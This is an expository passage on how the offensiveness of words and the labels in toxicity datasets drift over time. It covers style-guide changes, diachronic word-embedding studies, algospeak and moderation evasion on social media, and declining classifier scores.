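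Institutions sometimes take years to change the words they use for a group. The Gay Liberation Front formed in 1969, but The New York Times did not accept "gay" as an ordinary adjective for homosexual people until 1987. Laws can take even longer to change. Germany's criminal code kept *Schwachsinn* ("feeblemindedness") until 2021, and *From feeblemindedness to intellectual deficiency* discusses its replacement from the viewpoint of forensic psychiatry. The senators who recommended Rosa's Law admitted that they might not have considered the matter for quite some time if several states had not acted first.

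Other decisions come before much of the public has changed its usage. Editors often consult advocates and try to avoid offending the people they write about, who may be a small share of their readers. An institution can also change its vocabulary all at once. The National Health Interview Survey, a large American government survey, switched to "intellectual disability" in January 2011, three months after Rosa's Law (Stavrakantonaki, 2019, *Effect of a Public Policy Change on Respondent Reporting of Intellectual Disabilities*). The Harris Poll's result suggests that everyday speech changed much more slowly.

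Style guides also contradict one another. The Associated Press, whose rules many American newspapers follow, began to capitalise "Black" in June 2020 and decided a month later to keep "white" in lower case. The American Medical Association's manual, which medical journals use, adopted capitals for both in 2021. Public opinion can't have supported both policies, and most readers probably had no view.

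The American Psychological Association changed its advice on disability without declaring any phrase offensive. In the sixth edition of its manual, from 2009, it favoured person-first wording. In the seventh, from 2019, it also accepts identity-first wording and tells writers to follow the preference of the people they describe. An annotator checking a text for respectful language might have objected to "autistic people" under the older advice, but would have to accept it under the newer advice.

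Researchers can use the date a guide was revised to identify exactly when the correct answer changed, provided annotators were applying the guide's rules. If annotators were reporting their own reactions, the date is only a clue to when opinion might have changed, and researchers still have to ask people what they think.

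## Can shifting connotations be measured in old and new texts?

Researchers use old books and newspapers to trace changes in a word's connotations, the good or bad associations it carries besides its plain meaning. These texts go back much further than repeated surveys of offensive language, which cover only the last few decades. The usual tool is the word embedding, a list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near a word.

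### Words as lists of numbers

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. *Speciesism in everyday language* uses the sentence "please put the knife on the table" to explain how a program is trained to represent words as numbers. The program tries to predict the missing word "knife" from the words around it. After each attempt, it slightly adjusts the numbers attached to the words to make the right answer more probable. "Fork" fits many of the same gaps, so after enough text "fork" and "knife" have similar numbers.

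Such a list of numbers is called a vector, and it can be pictured as an arrow. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* used standard settings, with 300 numbers per word and four words of context on each side. Researchers usually compare two words by the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the products, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

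A simple measure of a group name's connotation is then

score = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a closely related score that places a group's name on a line between words such as "good" and "bad" or "love" and "hate".

### Comparing two periods

A single model trained on a century of books would blend old and new uses of a word, so researchers train a separate model on each decade or year. But training starts from random numbers, and only the angles between a model's word vectors carry meaning, so the whole set of vectors can be oriented differently in the 1950 model than in the 2000 model.

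Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), compared decades after turning one cloud to fit the other. Let each row of the matrix A be a word's vector in the earlier model, and the same row of B its vector in the later one. The aim is to find the rotation Q that brings the later vectors as close as possible to the earlier ones:

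minimise ‖BQ − A‖², with QᵀQ = I

The condition QᵀQ = I means that Q can rotate or reflect the cloud of points but not stretch it. Finding Q is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ.

An example in two dimensions needs only angles. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "kind", "cruel" and "Martian", and that the first two words have not changed:

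| Word | Earlier model | Later model | Later model turned back by 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kind" | 0° | 120° | 0° |
| "cruel" | 90° | 210° | 90° |
| "Martian" | 60° | 150° | 30° |

Before the correction, "Martian" seems to have moved by 90 degrees, as if it had become an unrelated word. After the correction, it has moved by 30 degrees. Its score rose from cos 60° − cos 30° = −0.37 in the earlier period to cos 30° − cos 60° = +0.37 in the later one, so its connotation has shifted from rather cruel to rather kind. With a real vocabulary, researchers fit the rotation to thousands of words, assuming that most of them have changed little.

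Rotating the whole cloud doesn't change the angles within it, so the connotation score stays the same. A bad alignment can therefore distort a measurement of how far a word has moved between periods, but not a score calculated within each period. The next three studies rely mainly on scores calculated within each period.

### A check against the census and old surveys

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used nine models, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Hamilton's team had trained the models on American texts and Google Books. To represent women, Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "female". To represent Asian Americans, they averaged the vectors of 20 surnames, most of them Chinese. They then measured whether occupations and adjectives lay closer to one group than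 to another. They left out Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

Unlike most work on connotations, the study's results could be checked against outside facts. In a model trained on Google News, an occupation's closeness to words for women explained half of the variation in women's share of the occupation (r² = 0.499). The link was weaker in the decade models, where one line fitted to all decades explained 24 per cent of the variation. Allowing for differences between decades raised this only to 30 per cent. A given score thus meant roughly the same thing in 1920 as in 1980, but it poorly predicted women's share of any single occupation.

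For stereotypes, Garg and colleagues used surveys in which Princeton students had picked the traits they associated with various nationalities. Changes in the students' answers about Chinese people between 1933 and 1969 matched changes in the texts fairly well (r² = 0.472). This is the most relevant result for label drift, since it compares a change in text with a change in what people reported. But it is fragile, because the published p-value implies that only 12 traits were compared. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9.

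In 1910 the adjectives closest to the Asian surnames, relative to white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990, though Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into a single word's rank. Adjectives' associations with men or women changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other consecutive decades, which fits the timing of the women's movement.

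### "Gay" and "homosexual" in one newspaper

Comparing two names for the same group helps separate changes in a word's connotations from changes in attitudes to the group, which should affect both names. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, tracked "gay" and "homosexual" in the New York Times from 1986 to 2015. They avoided having to align separately trained models by training one model on the whole archive and starting each year's model from its vectors. They trained ten models per year and averaged the results.

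For each name, the researchers found the 500 words whose vectors were closest to its own, then looked up how pleasant those words are in a published list of about 20,000 ratings, from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant). Over the 30 years, the neighbours of "gay" became more pleasant, while those of "homosexual" became slightly less so. In 1986 the closest neighbours of "homosexual" mostly concerned sex, including "premarital" and "promiscuity". In 2015 they included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "abhorrent", while those of "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality".

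The newspaper's own rules probably caused much of this apparent pejoration. By 2013 the Times allowed "homosexual" only for sexual activity, clinical references, quotations and paraphrases. In 2014 it printed 208 news and opinion paragraphs containing the word, compared with 3,669 containing "gay". Suppose hostile speakers use a word 100 times a year, and a new style rule cuts reporters' neutral uses from 900 to 100. The hostile share rises from 10 to 50 per cent although nobody has become more hostile. Regular readers would still see a larger share of hostile uses, so the word's connotation really would worsen. This differs from the euphemism treadmill, in which contempt for a group makes its name pejorative, because here the connotation worsens when respectful writers stop using the name.

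News events also affected the scores. The neighbours of "gay" were unusually unpleasant in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, and again in 2014, when the paper covered anti-gay laws in Uganda and Russia. The newspaper was reporting violence against gay people rather than expressing dislike of them. In 1993 the neighbours of "homosexual" were unusually pleasant because coverage of the debate about military service used words such as "pledge" and "readiness".

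Mendelsohn and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a second measure, which uses a list of 900 verbs to infer whom the writer sympathises with. "A attacks B" is an unpleasant sentence, for example, but its writer probably sides with B. On this measure too, writers' apparent view improved for "gay" and worsened for "homosexual", so news topics can't explain the whole divergence. The verb method also makes mistakes, such as counting a sentence about opponents who could not prove that gay marriage "harmed them" as strongly negative towards gay marriage. It also had little data for "homosexual" in 2015, when only 39 suitable phrases containing the word remained.

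The pleasantness ratings are themselves labels that people supplied once. Raters gave "heterosexual" 0.561, "gay" 0.388 and "homosexual" 0.333. Mendelsohn and colleagues removed such terms before scoring whole paragraphs, because the ratings would have carried the raters' prejudices into the result. The remaining ratings also reflect the opinions of one group at one time, and the study applies them unchanged to 30 years of text.

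### Two hundred years of books

This difficulty is greater in Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, which applies present-day ratings to books from 1800 to 1999. The study covers about 850 billion English words from Google Books and 14 groups, including Black, Irish, old, fat and poor people. For each decade, Charlesworth and colleagues listed the ten traits, out of about 600, that were closest to a group's names relative to a contrasting group's names, and averaged those traits' ratings.

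On average, only about a third of a group's top ten traits stayed on its list from one decade to the next, but nine of the 14 groups showed no significant trend in how pleasant their traits were. The traits became less positive for four groups (Asian, Native American, young and fat people) and more positive only for poor people. In these lists, the traits that set Black people apart from white people included "lonely" and "rebellious" in 1800 but "envious" and "untidy" by 1950. The study of stigma mentioned earlier, which covered 58 groups across the twentieth century, also found no overall trend in negativity.

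Surveys show more improvement than books do. In 1933, 75 per cent of Princeton students chose "lazy" as a trait of Black Americans, compared with 11 per cent in the early 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that respondents had learned to hide their prejudices, which indirect evidence from books would still reveal. That may be part of the explanation, but the top-ten method could also produce flat lines by itself, because it always picks the ten traits that most distinguish two groups, however small the differences have become. Another of the study's measures does show the differences shrinking. The correlation between the portraits of Black and white people across all the traits rose from 0.42 in 1900 to 0.73 in 1990. Books could therefore have described the two groups more similarly over time while the ten largest remaining differences stayed just as unflattering.

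The two studies also give opposite impressions of how books portrayed Asian people. Garg and colleagues found that words for outsiders, such as "barbaric", steadily lost their association with Asian surnames except around the Second World War. Charlesworth and colleagues found that the traits most distinctive of Asian people became less positive. Both used vectors from Hamilton's team, but they differed in the period they covered, the words they used to represent the group and the traits they tested. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so anyone who reports that a group's image has improved in print should show that the result holds with a different choice of words.

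### How much of the movement is noise?

In a rare word's vector, a few odd sentences can make a large difference. Suppose that each occurrence gives a rough reading of the word's true position, with a random error of variance σ². If the word occurs n times in each of two periods and its meaning doesn't change, the expected squared distance between its two estimated positions is

σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

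By this simplified calculation, a word that occurs 100 times per period will seem to have moved ten times as far as one that occurs 10,000 times, even though neither has moved.

In 2017, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman tested whether the usual measures of semantic change find change where there is none, in experiments that the *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes. They took 30 samples of text from 1999, so no word could have changed its meaning between them. The measures still found significant change, though less than in real historical text, and found more of it for rarer words. The researchers also shuffled historical text across the decades, which removes any real trend. Frequent words still appeared to change more slowly, a pattern that Hamilton's team had proposed as a law. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) reports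 that Dubossarsky and his colleagues concluded that this law and two others were not valid.

In the 2017 experiments, the share of variation in how much words changed that could be explained by their frequency differed by only 8 percentage points between real and shuffled text. In reply, *Word Embeddings* (2020) averaged 32 aligned models to cancel out some of the randomness, and the gap grew to between 27 and 37 points, depending on the type of model. Frequent words may well change more slowly after all, but the reply also confirms that a single model is too unstable to show it clearly.

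Shuffled text shows how much embeddings differ through noise alone, as a second round of labelling in the same month does for toxicity data. The connotation studies are less exposed to this noise than the proposed laws, since they average over many words and compare them within a period. Random error makes these scores fluctuate but doesn't usually create a trend that lasts for decades. The fast turnover in Charlesworth and colleagues' top-ten lists is more doubtful. Splitting the books of one decade at random into two halves and comparing their top tens would show how much of the turnover is chance. The result for "homosexual" in the Times is also vulnerable to noise, because the word grew rarer just as its neighbours became more negative. Averaging ten models reduces the randomness of training, but it can't make up for a shortage of sentences.

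The makeup of text collections also changes. The proportions of fiction and non-fiction in Google Books shift over time, so a word can acquire new neighbours because libraries hold more technical books. Charlesworth and colleagues checked their results against a smaller collection with a constant mix of genres and found similar patterns, except that the increase in similarity between groups was less consistent.

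### Concept creep

Some words broaden in meaning without becoming more positive or negative. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described a broadening he saw in psychology's terms for harm, which he called "concept creep". A concept can spread sideways to new kinds of cases, as "bullying" spread from playgrounds to workplaces, or downwards to milder ones. "Prejudice" once meant open hostility towards a group, and psychologists now also apply it to subtle or unconscious bias.

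A pleasantness score would not show this, so researchers measure breadth instead. They make a vector for each passage in which the word occurs and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of passages. A lower average indicates a broader meaning. Suppose three passages containing "trauma" all concern head injuries and each pair has a similarity of 0.8. If a passage about a humiliating job interview replaces one of them and has a similarity of 0.2 with each of the other two, the average falls from 0.8 to (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4.

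In work published between 2019 and 2021, Ekaterina Vylomova, Haslam and colleagues looked for changes in meaning in several decades of psychology abstracts. They found that "addiction" had spread from drugs to gaming and the internet, and that "harassment" and "trauma" had shifted towards psychological harm. This is reasonable evidence that specialists' usage widened, but some of the widening may not reflect a lower threshold for harm, since psychologists could not have written about internet addiction in 1980. The abstracts also can't show whether the general public's usage changed in the same way, and no corpus can settle the moral question of whether the wider concepts are better.

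Shifts in what these words mean can affect labelled data because the words appear in the instructions. If organisers ask annotators in 2016 and again in 2026 whether a comment is "harassment", the annotators may understand the word more broadly the second time. More comments would then get the label even if people found each of them as unpleasant as before.

### Words that keep their innocent sense

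Ordinary embeddings give each word one vector, which blends all its senses. If 95 per cent of the uses of "snowflake" concern the weather and 5 per cent mock someone as oversensitive, the vector will stay close to that of "blizzard", even though a moderator is interested in the insult.

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a list of English words that keep a harmless sense beside a derogatory one. They had two collections of text to draw on: American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums. They narrowed the candidates in stages:

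| Stage | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merge nine existing lists of abusive words | 21,263 |
| Keep singular dictionary forms of at least four letters with a full Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with both a derogatory and a neutral sense that occur in both collections, but are not extremely common | 2,503 |
| Have a small language model judge the definitions with the word itself hidden | 522 |
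| Have two larger models judge each word by the standards of the early twentieth century and of today, and keep those whose status changed | 23 |
| Check definitions and sample sentences by hand | 19 |

The survivors include "curry", "tart", "ratchet", "karen" and "snowflake", as well as the r-word in its adjectival form.

The researchers did not trust language models to judge past meanings unaided. Developers train models mostly on recent web text and then train them to avoid offence, so the models tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it always had been. In the fourth stage, the researchers therefore hid the word and any mention of dates, gave the model only the definitions, and asked whether at least one was offensive and at least one was not.

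That stage is puzzling, though, because all 2,503 words already had both a derogatory and a neutral sense in Wiktionary, so a model whose judgments matched the dictionary would have kept nearly all of them. With one version of the prompt, which included example sentences, the model did keep 2,427. Franzese and colleagues considered this too weak a filter and used the version that kept 522. The length of the final list therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompt.

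The researchers next asked the models to answer as a linguist of the early twentieth century, which raised the problem of past meanings again. Their prompt stated that two words, "snowflake" and the r-word, were not offensive in that role, and both are among the final 19. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20 per cent of their words, and runs of different models about 5 per cent. The researchers ran each model ten times, pooled its answers and kept the words that appeared in both models' pools. This removes one model's oddities but not a bias that both models share.

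All 19 words went from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because old newspapers seldom printed insults and extremist forums are full of them. These sources would have made it hard to find a reclaimed slur moving the other way. The list also doesn't show when the meanings changed. "Scab" already meant a strikebreaker in the nineteenth century, and people called each other swine long before 1770. One entry is uncertain, because the table of meanings has "knacker", a buyer of worn-out horses, where the table of frequencies has "knocker". HALTT is useful for testing whether a filter mistakes harmless text, such as a recipe, for an insult, but it is weak evidence of when words became derogatory.

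Newer models can give each occurrence of a word its own vector, which should help to separate the word's senses, but people don't always agree on which sense is meant. In *TempoWiC* (Loureiro, 2022), annotators compared pairs of tweets posted a year apart and decided whether a word such as "mask" or "virus" had the same meaning in both. Their agreement over 3,297 pairs was moderate (alpha 0.439). Even between the two annotators who agreed most on a given word, alpha ranged from 1 for "delta", which had become the name of a coronavirus variant, to 0.124 for "epicenter". The best program then available scored about 70 per cent on a measure where guessing would score 50. Asking annotators what a commenter meant, to check whether a label drifted because a word's meaning changed, therefore introduces some noise of its own.

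### From association to offence

Embeddings record which words writers use together, whereas a toxicity label records how a reader reacts, so a word can have unpleasant neighbours without readers finding it offensive. "Refugee", for example, appears in print beside "war", "hunger" and "drowning", but it isn't an insult. Garg and colleagues found that words related to Islam moved closer to words related to terrorism in the New York Times after the attacks of 1993 and 2001, but this doesn't mean that readers had begun to find the word "mosque" offensive.

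Connotations can still affect people's answers. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which respondents expressed less support for "homosexual rights" than for "gay and lesbian rights", mainly because of people with authoritarian attitudes. "Homosexual" was also the term that appeared near more negative words in print. However, the experiment compared only one pair of terms in one year, and it measured support for rights rather than how rude people found the terms.

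New Zealand's surveys would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train models on New Zealand websites and broadcasts from each survey year, score the same words and see whether the scores changed with the public's answers. The c-word would be a hard case because objections to it fell until 2021 and then rose. The texts would need to include unedited speech, because newspapers and books rarely print the words in the surveys.

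## How does content moderation change the words people use?

Content moderation affects the wording of social media posts, even though they may seem less edited than newspapers and books. Large platforms use software to find posts that break their rules, and people who expect it to penalise a word often choose another, such as "seggs" for "sex" or "unalive" for "kill". This wording is called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". The linguist Adam Aleksic, author of the 2025 book *Algospeak*, uses the term more broadly. He told Reuters that it means algorithms are affecting how we speak.

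In the narrower sense, algospeak is a form of language shift. People may drop a word to avoid moderation even if no reader minds it, whereas on the euphemism treadmill they drop a name because contempt has attached to it.

### The spread of "unalive"

The word "unalive" is older than its use on TikTok. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) traces its popularity to a 2013 *Ultimate Spider-Man* cartoon in which Deadpool explains a murderous plan without saying "the k-word". According to WBUR (2026), the word later spread to mental health communities on TikTok that were trying to avoid censorship. By April 2022, the journalist Taylor Lorenz was describing it as common in online videos, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Algospeak*.

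People then began using "unalive" in places where no filter could explain it. Bookishelf's review of Aleksic's *Algospeak* mentions a controversy over the Museum of Pop Culture's use of "unalive" instead of "suicide" in an exhibit about the singer Kurt Cobain. Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, quotes a reader who was furious that characters in a story for mature readers talked about "unaliving" themselves. Hughes and colleagues say that "unalive" now circulates as general slang, and Kirkus Reviews notes its use in ordinary conversation.

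These examples show that the word has spread into speech, but not how many people say it. Aleksic's book doesn't settle that either, since, according to Publishers Weekly, it draws on archival research and his own posts.

Anil Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, writes that people born in the twentieth century usually don't know what the word means unless they have children or study internet culture. This is one blogger's impression, but such a gap would affect labels. Suppose that 90 per cent of annotators who know the word would call the comment "Someone should unalive that referee" toxic, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. If 30 per cent of the annotator pool know the word, 41 per cent of votes will be "toxic". If 80 per cent know it a few years later, the figure will be 76 per cent. The majority label would change from "not toxic" to "toxic" even though nobody's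 view of threats had changed. Recruiting younger annotators could produce the same change without any time passing.

### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In a 2016 paper, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that people had switched to misspelled versions of the restricted tags. The misspellings became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15 to 30 per cent higher in the communities that used them, and posts there contained more material about self-harm. This is stronger evidence than most accounts of algospeak, because the restrictions are known to have existed and the posts cover several years.

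A follow-up by Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, used more than two million posts from the same community. Misspellings became more frequent and moved further from the original word. In the paper's title, for example, the second tag differs from the first by one letter and the third by two. Newcomers used the most altered spellings, and posts with more altered spellings received more likes. Instagram's restrictions may have started the practice, but it later seems to have spread partly as a fashion, with odd spellings serving as a sign of membership.

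The signals have since spread beyond spelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that also communicate through images and sounds, and notes that innocent material can become associated with eating disorders after a cultural event. A video's label could therefore go out of date even if the video contained no words.

### What TikTok users believe

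On TikTok, people mostly have to guess which words the software penalises. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, report that coded wording helped creators avoid penalties but often made it harder to produce good videos. They compiled a list of 70 coded terms in June 2022, searched TikTok for videos that used them and messaged 198 of the creators. They interviewed 19, aged 19 to 32, for about half an hour each. The interviewees had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and 15 of them lived in the United States.

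Nine of the creators had learned by trial and error which subjects they could post about without a penalty. Sixteen had concluded that TikTok looked for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment". The creators complained that the software ignored context, acted at random, missed real violations and treated marginalised groups unfairly. But one who spoke openly about abortion rights was surprised that others thought they needed coded language.

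The interviews explain why people use algospeak, but not how common it is, because the researchers approached only people who had already used it. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation. The creators interviewed also couldn't know why a particular video had failed. While searching for participants, however, the researchers found direct evidence that TikTok's search function recognised some codes. For three of the 70 terms, it showed no videos, only a reminder of TikTok's rules or a crisis hotline number.

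In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), YouTube says it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok give similar answers. But Aleksic told Reuters that TikTok suppresses "kill". Users have some reason to be suspicious, because documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ. TikTok said it had ended the practice.

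Mistaken beliefs about moderation can also change the words people use. In the summer of 2025, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant protests against immigration raids, which they thought the platforms were hiding. Aleksic found no evidence of this. But according to BBC News, he thought the coded videos spread further than plain ones because viewers who enjoyed being in on the joke engaged with them. Their success then convinced people that the censorship was real. An annotator who reads one of those captions in 2030 may think it is about an actual music festival.

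### Three uses that look alike

"Alphabet mafia" is a nickname for LGBTQ people. In the comment "The alphabet mafia strikes again", it could be a harmless way to avoid a clumsy filter, a hostile coded term or in-group slang. The writer may be a teacher who fears that "LGBTQ" would reduce the post's audience, a stranger who wants to sneer without using a slur, or a gay man teasing his friends. Hughes and colleagues report speculation that outsiders coined the nickname as an insult, but say that the people it describes have largely embraced it.

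People who think filters treat them unfairly are especially likely to use coded words to get harmless posts past them. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024), a researcher says many of the examples in a study of TikTok came from Black, transgender and queer creators. If developers later treat these coded words as signs of toxicity, the new filter will penalise the same people for adapting to the old one.

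Hostile coded terms can also be a response to moderation. In 2016, Google announced software for detecting online abuse. Jigsaw, which later released the Civil Comments labels, was developing it. Users of the message board 4chan then began using the names of technology companies for ethnic groups, such as "Google" for Black people. They wanted to make the software either miss the insult or block the company's own name.

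Other coded terms would exist even without content filters. *Stronger Together* (2025) distinguishes algospeak from dog whistles, which are political messages that appeal to one group without provoking another. People use dog whistles to keep other people from noticing the message, so better moderation software would not remove the reason for using them.

In-group slang would exist without filters too, but people may respell it because of them. Hughes and colleagues describe Black TikTok users who use altered spellings and emojis to keep familiar forms of address, including a reclaimed slur. They add that people with racist views may disguise words in the same ways.

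A search for a coded term also finds literal uses of it. For instance, "cornucopia" can stand for "homophobia", so the TikTok researchers had to discard videos about actual cornucopias.

### How old labels affect the next sample

A filter can change the text from which its own replacement will learn:

1. Annotators label a sample of posts, and developers train a filter on the labels.
2. The platform applies the filter, and some users change their wording to avoid it.
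3. Researchers collect a new sample. Because toxic posts are rare, they often look for them with a list of known insults or an existing classifier, which misses many coded posts.
4. Annotators who don't know the codes mark the remaining coded posts as harmless, and the next filter learns to ignore them.

Suppose people write 1,000 posts a month that use a certain slur as an insult. After a platform starts filtering the slur, 400 of the posts use a code instead. A keyword search for the slur now finds 600, so hostility seems to have fallen by 40 per cent although people write as many insults as before. If annotators learn the code and developers add it to the filter, users may move to another. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug says that TikTok soon learns a new spelling and people then change it again.

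A code can move only so far from the plain word, because its intended readers still have to understand it. In tests on language models, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that heavier disguise reduced comprehension as well as detection. BBC News reports that the comedian Alex Pearlman began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos about Epstein. Pearlman admits that much of his audience won't know whom he means, and annotators from outside that audience are even less likely to know.

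Researchers can interrupt the cycle by looking for new terms themselves. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, started with 749 toxic words and used embeddings to find others that appear in similar contexts. They considered any word whose cosine similarity to a known toxic word was at least 0.75, then checked these candidates by hand and rejected 36 per cent as harmless or irrelevant. Their data included about 100,000 labelled tweets from 2016 and 2017 and 76,378 posts from 2021 and 2022. An older classifier was less accurate on the later posts.

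So the method needs people who can recognise the new insults. It works best for misspellings and for new words that people use much as they used the old ones. It would probably miss a code word such as "Google" because the word's ordinary sense dominates its vector, as with "snowflake".

### Posts removed before sampling

Moderation also affects datasets by removing posts before researchers can collect them. Suppose a word appears in 500 posts. Half are hostile, and the other half are complaints, quotations and jokes between friends. A filter removes 80 per cent of the hostile posts and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the others. Researchers then find 50 hostile posts and 200 harmless ones, so the hostile share falls from 50 to 20 per cent. They might conclude that the word is becoming less offensive, even though people use it the same way as before. A filter that removed half of the hostile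 posts and half of the others would leave the hostile share at 50 per cent but make the word look rarer.

These removals don't change the label of any comment already in a dataset, so they don't affect a comparison based on anchor items. They can still affect re-annotation. Some researchers released only the ID numbers of the tweets they had labelled, so later teams had to download the text again. Tweets that Twitter or their writers had since deleted were missing. If the deleted tweets were more abusive than the rest, the later team would be relabelling a milder set.

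The size of the effect is hard to estimate and probably varies by platform. TikTok reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, but that total doesn't show how the removals changed the use of any particular word. According to the University of Illinois interview, there are no public statistics on which communities lose the most posts. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), which traced far-right sounds on TikTok, found that very little hateful content disappeared, even when the hate was explicit. The selection effect must therefore have been small for that material. The paper suggests that TikTok's reliance on user reports may explain why so little disappeared.

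Civil Comments is less affected by moderation than many datasets because its file includes rejected comments as well as approved ones. But it can't include comments that people chose not to write. According to BBC News, some people who want their posts to go viral avoid certain topics altogether.

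## Do toxicity classifiers get worse as language moves on?

If people keep replacing and disguising words, a classifier trained on old posts should make more mistakes on new ones. Researchers test this by comparing a classifier's predictions with human labels on posts from later and later periods. Scores fall in most of these tests, but the usual score can fall even if the classifier works as well as before.

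### A score that depends on the mix of posts

The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For hateful posts,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly flagged + missed)

Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If 50 of 100 posts are hateful, it catches 40, misses 10 and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Its F1 for hateful posts is (2 × 40) / (2 × 40 + 10 + 10) = 0.80, and its F1 for harmless posts is also 0.80.

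Suppose only 30 of the 100 posts are hateful. The same classifier catches 24, misses 6 and wrongly flags 14 of the 70 others. Its F1 on hateful posts drops to 48 / (48 + 14 + 6) = 0.71, and its F1 on harmless posts rises to 0.85. Someone who looked only at the F1 on hateful posts would wrongly think the classifier had become worse over time.

Accuracy, the share of posts a classifier gets right, also depends on how many of the posts are hateful. A classifier that catches 60 per cent of hateful posts and correctly passes 95 per cent of the rest is right about 92 per cent of the time when one post in ten is hateful, but 78 per cent when half are. Ali and colleagues report that models from Davidson and colleagues' 2017 study fell from 90 to 76 per cent accuracy on newer posts. Readers would need to know the share of hateful posts in each set before blaming new language for a fall of that size.

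### Six months of Italian tweets

An early test came from Contro l'odio ("Against Hate"), a project that has mapped hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter since 2018. In 2020 its researchers trained AlBERTo, an Italian language model, on about 11,000 labelled tweets from 2015 to 2017. They tested it on roughly 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Its F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330. Franzese and colleagues cited the study in 2026 as evidence that such models degrade sharply.

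Over the same six months, however, the share of tweets labelled hateful fell from 32.5 to 8.6 per cent. In September the model caught 53.5 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the others, a figure calculated from the published results. At those same rates, its F1 in February would have been 0.32, slightly below its actual score. The smaller share of hateful tweets is therefore enough to explain the whole decline in F1. In February the model caught more of the hateful tweets (71 per cent) but also wrongly flagged more of the others (about 24 per cent).

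The researchers also trained a version on about 10,000 tweets from the preceding five months, and it scored 0.429 in February. This is the study's best evidence that recent data helps. But the updated version caught only 54 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the rest, so the change was mainly that it flagged fewer tweets. Flagging fewer tweets raises F1 when hateful tweets are rare, and a model can learn how rare they are without learning any new words.

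Nobody knows why the hateful share fell so far. The same annotators labelled every month's tweets, and the researchers suspected that the guidelines' examples, from earlier years, no longer fitted what people were tweeting about. In January 2019, for instance, the most distinctive words concerned the Sea-Watch, a rescue ship that Italy would not allow into port.

### New topics

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, avoided the problem of changing shares. They took five datasets in four languages and split each one in two ways. In the random split, training and test posts came from the whole period. In the chronological split, the classifier learned from the oldest 70 per cent and sat its test on the newest 15 per cent. Both splits kept the share of abusive posts constant. The table gives the average F1 over abusive and harmless posts for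 language models of the BERT family:

| Dataset | Time span | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Chinese comments, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 |

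Two of the falls are large, and a change in the mix can't explain them. Jin and colleagues observe that the falls were larger over longer time spans, but results for the dataset with the longest span hardly changed.

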